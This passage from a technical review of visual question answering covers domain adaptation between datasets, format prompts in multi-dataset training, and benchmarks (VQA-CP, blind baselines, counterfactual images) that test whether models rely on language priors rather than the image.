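The mismatch is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the source dataset's question-answer pairs and the target's adjusted ones. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, the divergence is

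JSD = ½ × average over P of log₂(P/M) + ½ × average over Q of log₂(Q/M)

Nobody can compute this directly for long lists of numbers, because hardly any list occurs twice. A classifier can estimate it. The best possible classifier gives an example x a probability of P(x) / (P(x) + Q(x)) of coming from P. That is half of P/M, so its base-2 logarithm is log₂(P/M) − 1. The same holds for Q, which gives

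JSD = 1 + average log₂ of the probability that the best classifier gives to the correct dataset

A classifier that can only guess gives the correct dataset a probability of ½ every time, so the average logarithm is −1 and the divergence is 0. A classifier that is always certain and right gives a divergence of 1. In the earlier example, where 60% of dataset A's questions and 90% of dataset B's began with "What" and the rest with "Is", the divergence is 0.09. A real classifier may perform worse than the best possible one, so its estimate of the divergence tends to be too low.

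The answer loss stops the networks from destroying the meaning of the text. Chao and colleagues first train a scorer on the source dataset to estimate, without the image, how likely an answer is to be correct for a question, then apply it to the adjusted target text. If the scorer gives a correct answer probability p, the loss is −ln p, which is 0.11 for p = 0.9 and 2.30 for p = 0.1. If it gives a decoy probability p, the loss is −ln(1 − p), which is large when p is close to 1.

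The mismatch does not include the decoys, even when the target dataset supplies them. Suppose both datasets ask what is in a cup. In the source, the correct answer is "water" and the decoys are "coffee" and "juice", while in the target the correct answer is "sparkling water" and the decoys are "cat" and "cake". Making "sparkling water" resemble "water" is useful, but making "cat" resemble "coffee" is not. The same network adjusts both correct answers and decoys.

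Training alternates between the classifier and the two networks:

1. Start a new domain classifier of the same design as the one in the identification test.
2. Update it 500 times on batches of question-answer pairs, so that it learns to tell source pairs from adjusted target pairs.
3. Keep the classifier fixed and update the two networks five times, so that it becomes more likely to mistake target pairs for source pairs and the answer loss falls.
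4. Repeat the whole cycle 1,000 times.

This adds up to half a million updates of the classifier and 5,000 of the networks. Chao and colleagues set λ to 0.5 when the target included decoys and to 0.1 otherwise. They also sampled the source questions so that "what", "when" and the other question words were as common as in the target. Otherwise the networks, which were meant to change only the phrasing, might have learned to turn one type of question into another.

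For each target question, the source-trained VQA model receives the original image features with the adjusted question and options, and picks the highest-scoring option.

### Gains from questions, answers and decoys

The table gives the adapted model's accuracy for each kind of target-dataset information used during adaptation. The last two columns use the automatically generated decoys described earlier.

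| Supplied by the target | VQA− to Visual7W | Visual7W to VQA− | VQA− to Visual7W, new decoys | Visual7W to VQA−, new decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (direct transfer) | 53.4% | 28.1% | 46.1% | 45.6% |
| Questions | 53.6% | 28.1% | 46.2% | 45.9% |
| Correct answers | 54.5% | 29.7% | 47.6% | 45.9% |
| Correct answers and decoys | 55.7% | 33.6% | 47.6% | 47.8% |
| Questions and correct answers | 55.2% | 29.4% | 48.4% | 45.8% |
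| Questions, correct answers and decoys | 58.5% | 35.2% | 49.3% | 48.1% |
| Complete examples (within-dataset accuracy) | 65.7% | 55.6% | 52.0% | 53.7% |

Adaptation using questions, correct answers and decoys recovered 5.1 of the 12.3 points lost in moving from VQA− to Visual7W, and 7.1 of the 27.5 points lost in the other direction. Much of this gain came from the decoys. Adding them to the questions and correct answers raised accuracy by 3.3 and 5.8 points with the original decoys, but by only 0.9 and 2.3 points with the new ones. This is probably because the original decoys differ so much between the datasets. A model that has learned what Visual7W's wrong answers look like can reject them more easily, which raises its score without improving its understanding of images.

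Chao and colleagues compared their method with two general ones, CORAL and ADDA. CORAL, which matches only the means and covariances of the features, did worse than direct transfer in two of the four columns. ADDA, which also trains against a domain classifier but has no answer loss, scored 54.1% from VQA− to Visual7W. ADDA did not use decoys, so the fairest comparison is with the new method's 55.2% from questions and correct answers. The new method's advantage is 1.1 points in that column and 0.6 points or less in the other three.

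Accuracy on "when" questions in Visual7W improved the most, from 41.8% to 63.4%, compared with 80.3% for a model trained on Visual7W. VQA− contains hardly any "when" questions, so the source model's training data had few examples of their wording or answers. The other question types gained between 1 and 5 points. Adaptation helped more elaborate models about as much as the simple one. The two models with attention gained 4.7 points each on Visual7W, and 6.6 and 5.9 points on VQA−.

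Adaptation also needed little target data. The next table shows the results when Chao and colleagues used a sixteenth of the target data, about 4,400 examples from Visual7W or 9,600 from VQA−.

| Method | VQA− to Visual7W | Visual7W to VQA− | VQA− to Visual7W, new decoys | Visual7W to VQA−, new decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | 53.4% | 28.1% | 46.1% | 45.6% |
| Adapted, without target images | 58.2% | 35.2% | 49.1% | 48.0% |
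| Trained from scratch on the target sample | 53.9% | 44.1% | 39.7% | 43.1% |
| Source model fine-tuned on the target sample | 60.1% | 47.9% | 48.3% | 48.2% |

The adapted model lost at most 0.3 points compared with using all the target data. Fine-tuning did better than adaptation with the original decoys, by 12.7 points in one case, and about equally well with the new ones. Chao and colleagues treat fine-tuning as an upper bound that is not available in their setting, because it needs complete examples with images. But someone who has a dataset's questions, correct answers and decoys will usually have the images too, and could fine-tune instead.

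The method did help across a wider range of datasets. With the new decoys and a sixteenth of the target data, it improved on direct transfer for 19 of the 20 ordered pairs among Visual7W, VQA−, Visual Genome, COCO-QA and VQA2−. The exception was VQA− to VQA2−, where accuracy fell by 0.1 points. Gains averaged 2.7 points overall and 4.5 points for pairs that included COCO-QA, but were close to zero for pairs of similar datasets such as Visual Genome and Visual7W.

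Chao and colleagues also tested their method with a long list of candidate answers instead of a few options. Adaptation from VQA− to COCO-QA raised accuracy from 16.7% to 24.0%, compared with 26.9% for a model trained on the target sample. This test was possible because their model takes each candidate answer as an input, so it can score answers that the source dataset lacks. Hu, Chao and Sha use a related design in *Learning Answer Embeddings for Visual Question Answering*. Their model learns one list of numbers for the image and question together and another for each answer, and is trained to make the correct answer the most likely match.

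### Why aligning the questions gains so little

For VQA− and Visual7W, the question alone is enough to identify its dataset 69.7% of the time. Yet aligning only the questions raised accuracy by at most 0.3 points, and in one case not at all.

Chao and colleagues suggest that differences in the answers hurt performance more than differences in the questions. Aligning only the answers gave larger gains than aligning only the questions in three of the four columns, and the same gain in the fourth. Much of the loss also comes from the decoys, and changing the questions cannot recover that part.

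Another explanation is that matching two distributions does not ensure that questions of the same kind are matched. Suppose half the questions in each dataset ask about colours and half ask about numbers. If a network turned every colour question into a number question and vice versa, the domain classifier could not tell the datasets apart, but the VQA model would answer almost everything wrongly. When the target dataset supplies only questions, the method has no answer loss to prevent this mistake. Chao and colleagues similarly say that adding answers to questions gives a better measure for matching the datasets.

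The VQA model may already handle the phrasing that identifies a dataset. If so, alignment removes a harmless difference, like the word "please" in the earlier example. Researchers could check this by rerunning the identification test on the adjusted questions. If the classifier could no longer identify the dataset but VQA accuracy had not improved, the differences it had relied on were probably harmless, provided that the adjustment had kept the meaning of the questions. If the classifier could still identify the dataset, the alignment had failed.

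### Adapting without any target answers

Zhang and colleagues object that the 2018 method needs the target dataset's correct answers. They wanted to adapt open-ended models using only the target's images and questions, which rules out the answer loss and the decoys. They also point out that most of the 2018 method's gains came from answers and decoys, and that training a new classifier in every cycle takes a lot of computation.

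*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) presents a technique called gradient reversal, in which a network has three parts. A feature extractor turns the input into a list of numbers, a label predictor uses the list to give the answer, and a domain classifier uses it to guess which dataset the input came from. The label predictor learns only from source examples, because the target examples have no labels. The domain classifier learns from both.

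Ordinary training works backwards through a network, calculating whether raising or lowering each number would reduce the error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Ganin and Lempitsky put a special layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. It changes nothing in the forward direction but multiplies the signal by a negative number in the backward direction. If a higher value for some feature would help the classifier recognise the dataset, the classifier still learns to use that feature, but the extractor learns to lower its value. Both parts learn in the same pass, so there is no need to alternate between them.

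This technique is directly connected to the theorem of Ben-David and colleagues, whose limit on target error includes D, the largest gap between the two datasets in how often a pair of models disagrees. Ganin and Lempitsky show that D, measured on the extracted features, is at most 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the accuracy of the best domain classifier on a balanced test, provided the classifier is flexible enough to represent every such disagreement. If the best classifier can only guess, D is zero. The theorem's other term, the lowest total error that one model can achieve on both datasets, can still grow. It would be large in the example where colour questions and number questions swap places.

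Zhang and colleagues found that training a VQA model and a domain classifier together was very unstable, because the two goals compete. They repeated those runs several times and kept only the models that did not collapse. Their own method separates the two goals, and it adapts only the image features:

1. Extract features from the source images in the VQA model's usual way.
2. Train a new feature extractor on images from both datasets. One loss keeps its output for source images close to the original features, and a domain classifier with gradient reversal makes the two datasets harder to tell apart.
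3. Freeze the extractor and train the VQA model on the source dataset using its features.
4. Apply the extractor and the VQA model to the target dataset.

They tested this with MAC on their restyled images.

| Method | VQA v2 | CLEVR | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 54.0% | 95.8% | 44.6% |
| Restyled images, direct transfer | 41.0% | 45.9% | 37.3% |
| Restyled, gradient reversal during VQA training | 42.2% | 45.7% | 37.4% |
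| Restyled, two-stage method | 42.8% | 46.7% | 38.5% |
| Restyled, trained with target labels | 49.1% | 90.0% | 42.1% |

The two-stage method recovered 1.8 of the 8.1 points available on VQA v2, 1.2 of 4.8 on GQA and only 0.8 of 44.1 on CLEVR. Another method, which matches the averages and spreads of the features, did almost as well overall and slightly better on GQA.

In a separate test on restyled CLEVR images, the two-stage method raised the accuracy of four models by 2.4 to 8.9 points and lowered LXMERT's. Fine-tuning on a labelled tenth of the restyled images was better for all five models. MAC, for example, scored 62.6% with direct transfer, 65.2% with the two-stage method and 82.1% after fine-tuning.

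Zhang and colleagues report only marginal gains for pairs of real datasets. One obstacle was instability. Another is that aligning image features can do little for VQA v2, GQA and Visual Genome, because their images are already similar and they differ in their questions and answers.

### Adapting with some labelled examples

VizWiz is a natural case for adaptation because it is far smaller than VQA v2 and its photographs are very different. In *Open-Ended Visual Question Answering by Multi-Modal Domain Adaptation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) first trained a model on VQA v2, then continued training it on labelled examples from both datasets with several losses. One penalises wrong answers. Another reduces the maximum mean discrepancy, the distance measure described earlier, between the datasets, separately for image features, question features and the two combined. The last comes from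 a domain classifier with gradient reversal.

| Share of VizWiz training questions used | Trained on VizWiz only | Fine-tuned from VQA v2 | Adapted from VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth (2,500) | 39.51% | 43.39% | 45.02% |
| One quarter (5,000) | 43.75% | 47.71% | 48.93% |
| One half (10,000) | 47.48% | 50.12% | 52.32% |
| All (20,000) | 53.11% | 53.97% | 55.87% |

Adaptation beat fine-tuning by 1.2 to 2.2 points at every training set size. The benefit of starting from VQA v2 shrank as the labelled data grew, from 3.9 points with an eighth of the questions to 0.9 with all of them. Adaptation with 5,000 labelled questions did better than training from scratch on 10,000, so adaptation is most useful when labels are scarce.

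Existing adaptation methods, followed by fine-tuning, were little better than fine-tuning alone, and gradient reversal alone was slightly worse (53.65%). Of the 1.9 points that Xu and colleagues gained, 1.5 came from aligning image and question features separately. That step also added the answer loss on both datasets, so alignment may not account for all of the 1.5 points. The result may still help explain why aligning questions did so little in 2018, because here the labelled target answers could keep the alignment from changing what the questions meant.

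In the objective, the answer loss on VQA v2 has a thousandth of the weight of the one on VizWiz, and the alignment losses have weights between 0.003 and 0.025. Zhang and colleagues take these small weights as a sign of how hard it is to benefit from a source dataset without target labels.

### Training on many datasets at once

By 2023, a general model could do about as well on VizWiz without any training on it. Liu, Li and colleagues built one, LLaVA-1.5, by connecting an image encoder to a language model and training it on a mixture of public datasets. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that it scored 53.6% on VizWiz, and 57.5% in a version that took higher-resolution images. Xu and colleagues had needed all 20,000 labelled questions to reach 55.87%.

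Mixing datasets is an older practice. Lu, Goswami and colleagues (2019), in *12-in-1*, trained one model on 12 datasets for four kinds of task, with a marker in the input to indicate the task. Compared with training a separate model for each dataset, this raised accuracy from 71.2% to 72.6% on VQA v2, from 59.1% to 60.1% on GQA and from 34.1% to 36.4% on Visual Genome. Shared photographs are a problem here too, since every test image of Visual7W was in the training or validation data of Visual Genome. Lu and colleagues therefore removed all test images from the training data of every dataset, which reduced that data by about 11%.

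Models trained on a mixture of VQA datasets can learn to answer too briefly, because most answers in those datasets are one or two words long. When a user asked InstructBLIP, an earlier model, whether a picture was unusual and requested a detailed explanation, it replied "yes". Liu and colleagues attribute this to vague prompts that do not indicate the form of answer, and to the language model itself not being trained. They added one sentence to the end of each VQA question: "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." The model could then learn to give short answers when that sentence was present, rather than to questions about pictures in general.

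The table shows how some of their changes affected results on three benchmarks. GQA requires short answers, MME has yes/no questions and is scored as a points total, and MM-Vet tests longer, conversational answers.

| Stage | GQA | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | – | 809.6 | 25.5 |
| VQA v2 added | 47.0 | 1197.0 | 27.7 |
| Format prompt added | 46.8 | 1323.8 | 26.3 |
| More datasets, a better connector and higher resolution | 51.4 | 1450 | 30.3 |
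| GQA's training data added | 62.0 | 1469.2 | 30.7 |

The format prompt raised the MME score but slightly lowered the other two. In the last row, adding GQA's training data raised accuracy on GQA by 10.6 points and barely changed the MM-Vet score. A model trained on a broad mixture can therefore still learn a great deal from one dataset that is useful mainly for that dataset. Mixing solves the transfer problem for the datasets in the mixture, because the model has trained on them, but accuracy may still drop on a new one.

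Format prompts soon became common. According to *HyperINF* (2024), which reused LLaVA-1.5's training data, the questions from VQA v2, GQA, OK-VQA and OCR-VQA all come with an instruction to answer in a single word or phrase, while multiple-choice questions come with an instruction to give the option's letter. *Cambrian-1* (2024) describes an "answer machine phenomenon", in which a model does well on VQA benchmarks but gives curt replies in conversation. Adding format prompts during training greatly improved the model's conversation without changing its benchmark scores.

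*Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) goes further and tells Molmo, a family of open vision-language models, which dataset each question came from. It puts a tag such as "vqa2:" in front of the question because each dataset has its own quirks. DocVQA, for example, requires the exact words of the document, and ChartQA requires numbers without commas. The model learns to use a dataset's style only when it sees the tag.

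In 2018, Chao and colleagues tried to hide the dataset of origin from the model. A tag instead names the dataset, so that the model can keep that dataset's habits separate from its other behaviour. But this only works for habits that the tag can switch on and off, such as the length of an answer. The model can still learn to guess "tennis" whenever a question begins "What sport is", whether or not the question has a tag.

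Makers of these mixtures must also decide how often to draw from each dataset. Deitke and colleagues sampled in proportion to the square root of a dataset's size, so a dataset 100 times larger than another supplied only ten times as many training examples. They then adjusted some rates by hand. In *Molmo2* (2026), Clark, Zhang and colleagues extended the mixture to video, with about 9 million examples from 104 datasets, 32 of which are multiple-choice or short-answer datasets about images. They reduced the share of video questions because the model learned them quickly, and increased the share of tasks it learned slowly, such as pointing at objects in a video.

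Researchers still adapt models to datasets by fine-tuning. In the 2025 comparison described earlier, Huang and colleagues found that limiting how far the weights move helped on distant datasets. But much of the adjustment to a dataset's style now happens in the prompt. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), a study of vision-language models of different sizes, used one prompt for most multiple-choice benchmarks, another for fill-in questions and no added instruction for MME. It kept the prompts supplied with three other benchmarks.

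The choice of prompt can favour some models over others. *Promptception* (2025) tested many wordings, found that the best way to ask for an option letter differs between open and proprietary models, and used different wording for each. A score on an unfamiliar dataset therefore depends partly on how well the prompt explains the expected answer, and testers who compare models should publish their prompts with the scores.

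## Checking whether a model answers without looking at the image

Adapting a model to a dataset's style does not stop it from guessing answers from the wording of the questions. The identification test does not detect this problem either. A dataset fingerprint reveals where a question came from, while an answer shortcut reveals what its answer probably is. A regularity can be one, the other or both, as these invented examples show:

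- Fingerprint only: the word "please" in the earlier example names the dataset and gives no help with the answer.
- Shortcut only: in two datasets, A and B, the answer to "Is there a dog?" is "yes" nine times in ten. The question says nothing about its origin, but a model can score 90% on it without the image.
- Both: in dataset A, the answer to every question that begins "Can you see" is "yes", and dataset B has no questions with that opening.

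A direct transfer test would not reveal the dog shortcut, because a model that learned it from A would score just as well on B. The "Can you see" shortcut could cause a large drop in score on B, since training on A would not require the model to check whether an object is there.

Chao and colleagues call the causes of poor transfer between datasets "orthogonal" to the biases within a single dataset. They conclude that a better score on one dataset does not mean a smaller drop in performance on another. That conclusion is sound, but the two problems overlap whenever the same regularity both identifies the dataset and lets a model answer without looking at the image.

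A blind model gets the question but not the image, so its score shows how well a model can do from the text alone. In *HumanVQA* (2026), for example, models scored 49–60% without the images and 57–94% with them. A high blind score shows that a model could do well by guessing from the text, but finding out whether a model guesses even when it has the image requires changing the test.

### Common answers in the first VQA dataset

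Like "tennis", "2" and "yes" were safe guesses for some questions in VQA v1. Goyal and colleagues found that "2" was correct for 39% of the questions that begin "How many", and that answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" scored 87%. One cause is that the workers could see the photograph while they wrote the questions, so they asked whether there was a clock tower, for example, only when there was one.

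Making "yes" and "no" equally common across the whole dataset would not have stopped models from guessing from a question's opening words. The answer was "yes" for 98% of the questions that begin "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those that begin "Is the man standing". Goyal and colleagues therefore balanced VQA v2 question by question, with pairs of similar photographs. The pairs raised the entropy of the answers to each type of question, a measure of how evenly they are spread, by 56% on average. The balance was imperfect even where workers found a second image, because the most common new answer was the same as the old one for about 9% of the questions.

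The table shows how four models did on the validation questions of VQA v1 and VQA v2. The third column gives results for models trained on a part of VQA v2's training data about as large as VQA v1's.

| Model | Trained and tested on v1 | Trained on v1, tested on v2 | Trained on part of v2, tested on v2 | Trained on all of v2, tested on v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 48.2% | 41.4% | 41.5% | 43.0% |
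| Basic model with image | 54.4% | 47.6% | 49.2% | 51.6% |
| HieCoAtt | 57.1% | 50.3% | 51.9% | 54.6% |
| MCB | 60.4% | 54.2% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

HieCoAtt, which uses attention to both the image and the question, and MCB, which won the 2016 VQA challenge, were among the models trained on v1 that lost 6 to 7 points when tested on v2. Goyal and colleagues take this drop as proof that the models had exploited language priors. The score of the blind model, which sees only the question, supports this because it fell by as much as the others. MCB's lead over the blind model was about 12 points on v1 and 13 on v2, so MCB's loss came from the part of its score that the text alone could supply. Training on the same amount of balanced data widened the lead to 14.6 points, which suggests that MCB then made more use of the image.

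Yes/no questions suffered most. MCB's accuracy on them fell from 81.2% to 70.4%, compared with about 3 points on the other types.

The pairs also allow a stricter check, because a model that gives the same answer for both photographs is wrong about at least one of them, unless the pair is among the 9% with matching answers. After training on v1, HieCoAtt gave the same answer for 59.9% of the pairs and got both right for only 13.5%. After training on v2, the figures were 49.4% and 17.7%.

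### Changing the common answers between training and test

VQA v2 weakened the shortcuts, but the ones that remain are the same in its training and test data, so learning them still pays. VQA-CP, the re-divided dataset described earlier, removes that reward (its name stands for "changing priors"). Agrawal and colleagues divided the questions in three steps:

1. They grouped the merged questions by question type (the first few words) and correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go into the same group if both answers are "white".
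2. They assigned each whole group to either the training set or the test set, choosing training groups that covered as many of the test set's words as possible.
3. They stopped adding to the test set when it held about a third of the data.

No combination of question type and answer therefore appears in both the training and test sets. In the version built from VQA v1, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. Both sets contain the same kind of photographs. In the version built from VQA v2, the 1,000 most common training answers cover 95.7% of the test answers, so missing answers can explain little of any drop in accuracy.

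The table compares models trained and tested on VQA v2 with the same models trained and tested on VQA-CP v2.

| Model | All questions, VQA v2 | All questions, VQA-CP v2 | Yes/no, VQA v2 | Yes/no, VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.1% | 8.8% | 64.4% | 19.4% |
| Blind | 43.0% | 16.0% | 68.0% | 35.1% |
| Basic model with image | 51.6% | 19.7% | 73.1% | 34.3% |
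| NMN | 51.6% | 27.5% | 73.4% | 38.9% |
| SAN | 52.0% | 25.0% | 68.9% | 38.4% |
| MCB | 59.7% | 36.3% | 77.9% | 41.0% |

NMN assembles a network to suit each question, and SAN applies attention to the image in two steps. The four models with access to the image lost between 23 and 32 points. Their yes/no scores fell below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests they were repeating the usual training answers.

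The test is severe, though. If the training answers to one type of question are all "no", always answering "no" to that type fits the training data. The drop shows that models use a shortcut when the data contain one, but it does not show that they cannot read the image.

Agrawal and colleagues proposed GVQA, a model based on SAN that uses separate parts for two jobs. One part recognises what is in the relevant area of the image, and the other predicts from the question what kind of answer would fit, such as a colour. GVQA scored 31.3% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 25.0% for SAN, but it scored 3.8 points below SAN on VQA v2.

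### Training beside a blind model

Another remedy keeps the model's design and changes its training. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a blind model to predict the answer from the shortcut alone. For VQA-CP, it sees only the question type. They then freeze it and train the main model beside it, scoring the two together:

combined probability of an answer ∝ m × b

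Here m is the main model's probability and b is the blind model's, and the products are rescaled to add up to 1. At test time, they use only the main model.

Suppose the blind model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.8 for questions about the colour of bananas, and "green" and "white" 0.1 each. If the main model splits its remaining probability evenly between the other two answers, it needs to give "yellow" only 0.53 for the combined probability to reach 0.9 when the banana is yellow, but it needs to give "green" 0.98 when the banana is green. The main model therefore learns little from yellow bananas, and most of its training signal comes from examples whose answers can't be predicted from the question alone.

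Multiplying the probabilities has a justification in Bayes' rule. Suppose that, once the answer is known, the question type tells us nothing more about the rest of the example. The probability of an answer is then proportional to

p(answer | rest of the example) × p(answer | question type) / p(answer)

The blind model supplies the second term, and this pushes the main model towards the first. Clark and colleagues leave out the division because they also want to remove the effect of each answer's overall frequency.

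That assumption often fails, because the main model may be able to detect when the blind model is likely to be wrong. It can then learn to offset the blind model's contribution, and it keeps doing so after the blind model is removed. Clark and colleagues saw this in a text task with three possible answers and a planted clue. When the clue was uninformative, the main model gave the answer it suggested a probability of 22.5%, whereas a neutral model would give 33%.

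They therefore let the main model choose how far to trust the blind one, by raising b to a power g that it sets for each example:

combined probability of an answer ∝ m × b^g

The weight g controls how much the blind model, which doesn't see the image, influences the prediction. When g is 0, the blind model has no influence. For "How many animals?" with the typical answer "2", g was 5.61. For a picture of 17 birds, it was 0.17. The main model could defeat the method by always setting g to 0, so one version adds a penalty to keep the blind model's contribution from being ignored.

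On VQA-CP v2, accuracy was 39.2% with ordinary training, 39.9% with the simple product, 48.7% with the version with g, and 52.1% with the version with the penalty. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the strength of the penalty on the test set because they had no other suitable data.

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, train the blind model at the same time as the main one. The blind model produces a number between 0 and 1 for each answer, and they multiply the main model's scores by these numbers during training. In their example, this cuts the loss for a yellow banana from 0.22 to 0.06 and raises the loss for a green one from 0.69 to 1.20.

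RUBi raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 38.5% to 47.1%. Accuracy rose from 42.9% to 68.7% on yes/no questions and from 12.8% to 20.3% on number questions, but stayed at 43.2% on all other questions. On VQA v2, where guessing still helps, RUBi lowered accuracy from 63.1% to 61.2%.

### How methods exploited the test

In VQA-CP, answers that are common for a question type in the training set are rare in the test set, and the reverse. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that a method can therefore do well just by doing the opposite of what the training data suggest. Most of the published methods they reviewed used this pattern, deliberately or not, which explains the uneven gains.

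To show this, they built methods with no practical value and tested them on VQA-CP v2. One ignores the image and most of the question, and picks answers at random, favouring those that were rare for the question type in training. Another runs an ordinary model but rules out its first-choice answer. The third, the random-image method, pairs training questions with the wrong images and penalises the model for still giving the right answer. The last column shows accuracy on 8,000 questions held back from the training set, where the usual answers are the same as in training.

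| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All test questions | Held-back training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 64.7% |
| Random answers, rare ones favoured | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 31.8% | 24.4% |
| Ordinary model, first choice forbidden | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% | 40.6% | 30.9% |
| Random-image method, weak penalty | 75.1% | 24.3% | 46.0% | 51.2% | 59.3% |
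| Random-image method, strong penalty | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 55.4% | 54.2% |

Random answers beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. The strong penalty gave the highest overall test score but lowered the score on the held-back questions by 10.5 points.

Two common practices had hidden this trade-off. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so many researchers chose their settings on the test set, which favours the settings that best reverse the training answers. They also measured ordinary accuracy by retraining the method on VQA v2, where the answers are already balanced and there is little to reverse. When Teney and colleagues checked the strong penalty that way, it lowered accuracy by only 2.7 points.

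Teney and colleagues recommend testing one trained model on both the test set and held-back training questions, and concentrating on the "other" questions, which are hard to get right by chance. By that standard, RUBi's gain disappears. On the "other" questions in the test set, the two best versions of Clark and colleagues' method scored 45.6% and 47.0%, against 44.0% for Teney and colleagues' ordinary model, though differences in how the two groups built their models may explain part of the gap. The weak random-image penalty gained 2 points on these questions and lost about 2 on the held-back "other" questions. Teney and colleagues think a mild penalty like this may bring a real improvement in generalisation.

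For new datasets, they suggest testing several kinds and degrees of distribution shift and using counterfactual examples, in which a change to the image or question changes the answer.

### Testing current models with and without the image

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, kept the images fixed and changed the questions. They took 540 images from 21 public benchmarks, covering tasks such as reading text, interpreting charts and spatial reasoning, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. It wrote the first by making the original question harder, and the next two by combining smaller questions about the image. It wrote the fourth from the image alone, so the wording does not come from an existing benchmark. Another language model marked the answers.

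Singla and colleagues tested eleven models and also ran the six smaller open-weight models without the images. The table gives the results for the original question and for the one written from the image alone.

| Model | Original question | Written from image | Original, no image | Written from image, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.3% | 35.9% | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3% | 42.0% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
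| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.8% | 38.4% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6% | 31.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.1% | 33.3% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 58.9% | 27.3% | – | – |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2% | 15.9% | 6.7% | 3.7% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 47.2% | 13.2% | 7.0% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B | 45.7% | 12.6% | 5.6% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 39.8% | 15.2% | 5.4% | 2.6% |

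Singla and colleagues report that open models score 10–16% on the hardest questions and proprietary ones 27–38%, but the highest score they list for those questions belongs to Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model. Some of the reported scores may also be too low. Averaging their results by category, weighted by the number of questions, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 51.9% on the hardest questions instead of the reported 35.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 47.6% instead of 31.6%. These averages differ from the reported scores for six models and match them for the other five. Either way, every model did worse on the hardest questions than on the original ones.

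The drop is weak evidence of guessing, because the new questions are also harder. Human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the answers that Gemini had written for the hardest set. The six models answered 40–69% of the original questions correctly with the images and 5–9% without them, which shows that they used the images and that the text alone reveals little about the answers. This test cannot show whether a model that got a question wrong with the image misread it or gave a typical answer regardless of what it showed.

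Singla and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers and for following a set format. Its accuracy rose by 17 to 27 points on held-out questions of the types it had trained on. On 200 questions from other sources, it rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%, depending on the training questions. The whole gain is therefore unlikely to have come from learning the format, but this does not show that the model had been guessing before.

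### Images that contradict the expected answer

It is easier to tell whether a model misread an image or guessed when the image contradicts the expected answer. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) used generated pictures that break common sense, such as a burning ice cube. The best model got about 60% of the 4,698 questions right, compared with 96.0% for people. However, a picture of something impossible may be hard to interpret for other reasons. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) partly addresses this by pairing each altered image with the original, to check that the model can answer the question about the original.

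In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) collected 4,500 examples of rare but real scenes instead of impossible ones. In one picture, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum whose correct answer is 114, and most leading models reported that he wrote 114. Ma and colleagues also dropped the assumption that all models would give the same answer without the image. They first asked each model the questions without the image, removed those it answered correctly, and counted how often it repeated its wrong answers to the rest when shown the image.

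| Model | Correct | Repeated its blind answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.9% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% | 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.9% | 30.4% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 63.0% | 30.0% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 42.9% | 51.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 21.5% | 72.1% |

GPT-5.5 was wrong on 30.1% of these questions, and 87% of its errors repeated the answer it gave without the image. Each question has four options, so if the errors were spread evenly over the three wrong ones, only a third would match that answer. Overall, the rate of repeated answers fell with model size in every family Ma and colleagues tested, apart from a levelling-off between the two largest InternVL3 models. Their conclusion that larger models are no better at resisting their expectations therefore holds only for some categories of question.

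*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested counting with 554 pairs of generated pictures, such as a normal rabbit and one with four ears. Across 16 models, average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on the altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on the normal pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Models gave the usual number for about two thirds of the pictures with a part removed, compared with 22–36% of those with parts added.

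These errors do not depend on the wording of the question. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal", the results hardly changed. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on the altered pictures by 4.3 points. The models seem to recognise the animal in the picture and then recall how many legs or ears it normally has. Withholding the image would not reveal this shortcut, because the models need the image to recognise the animal.

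Attempts to make models look more carefully have had limited success. Warning them that some images were altered raised average accuracy to 53.8%. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points on average. But Ma and colleagues found that telling Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step lowered its accuracy on their questions from 51.3% to 43.1%. They raised its accuracy to 59.0% by fine-tuning it on sentences describing rare but real exceptions to its strongest predictions.

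## Measuring whether a model amplifies the skews in its training data

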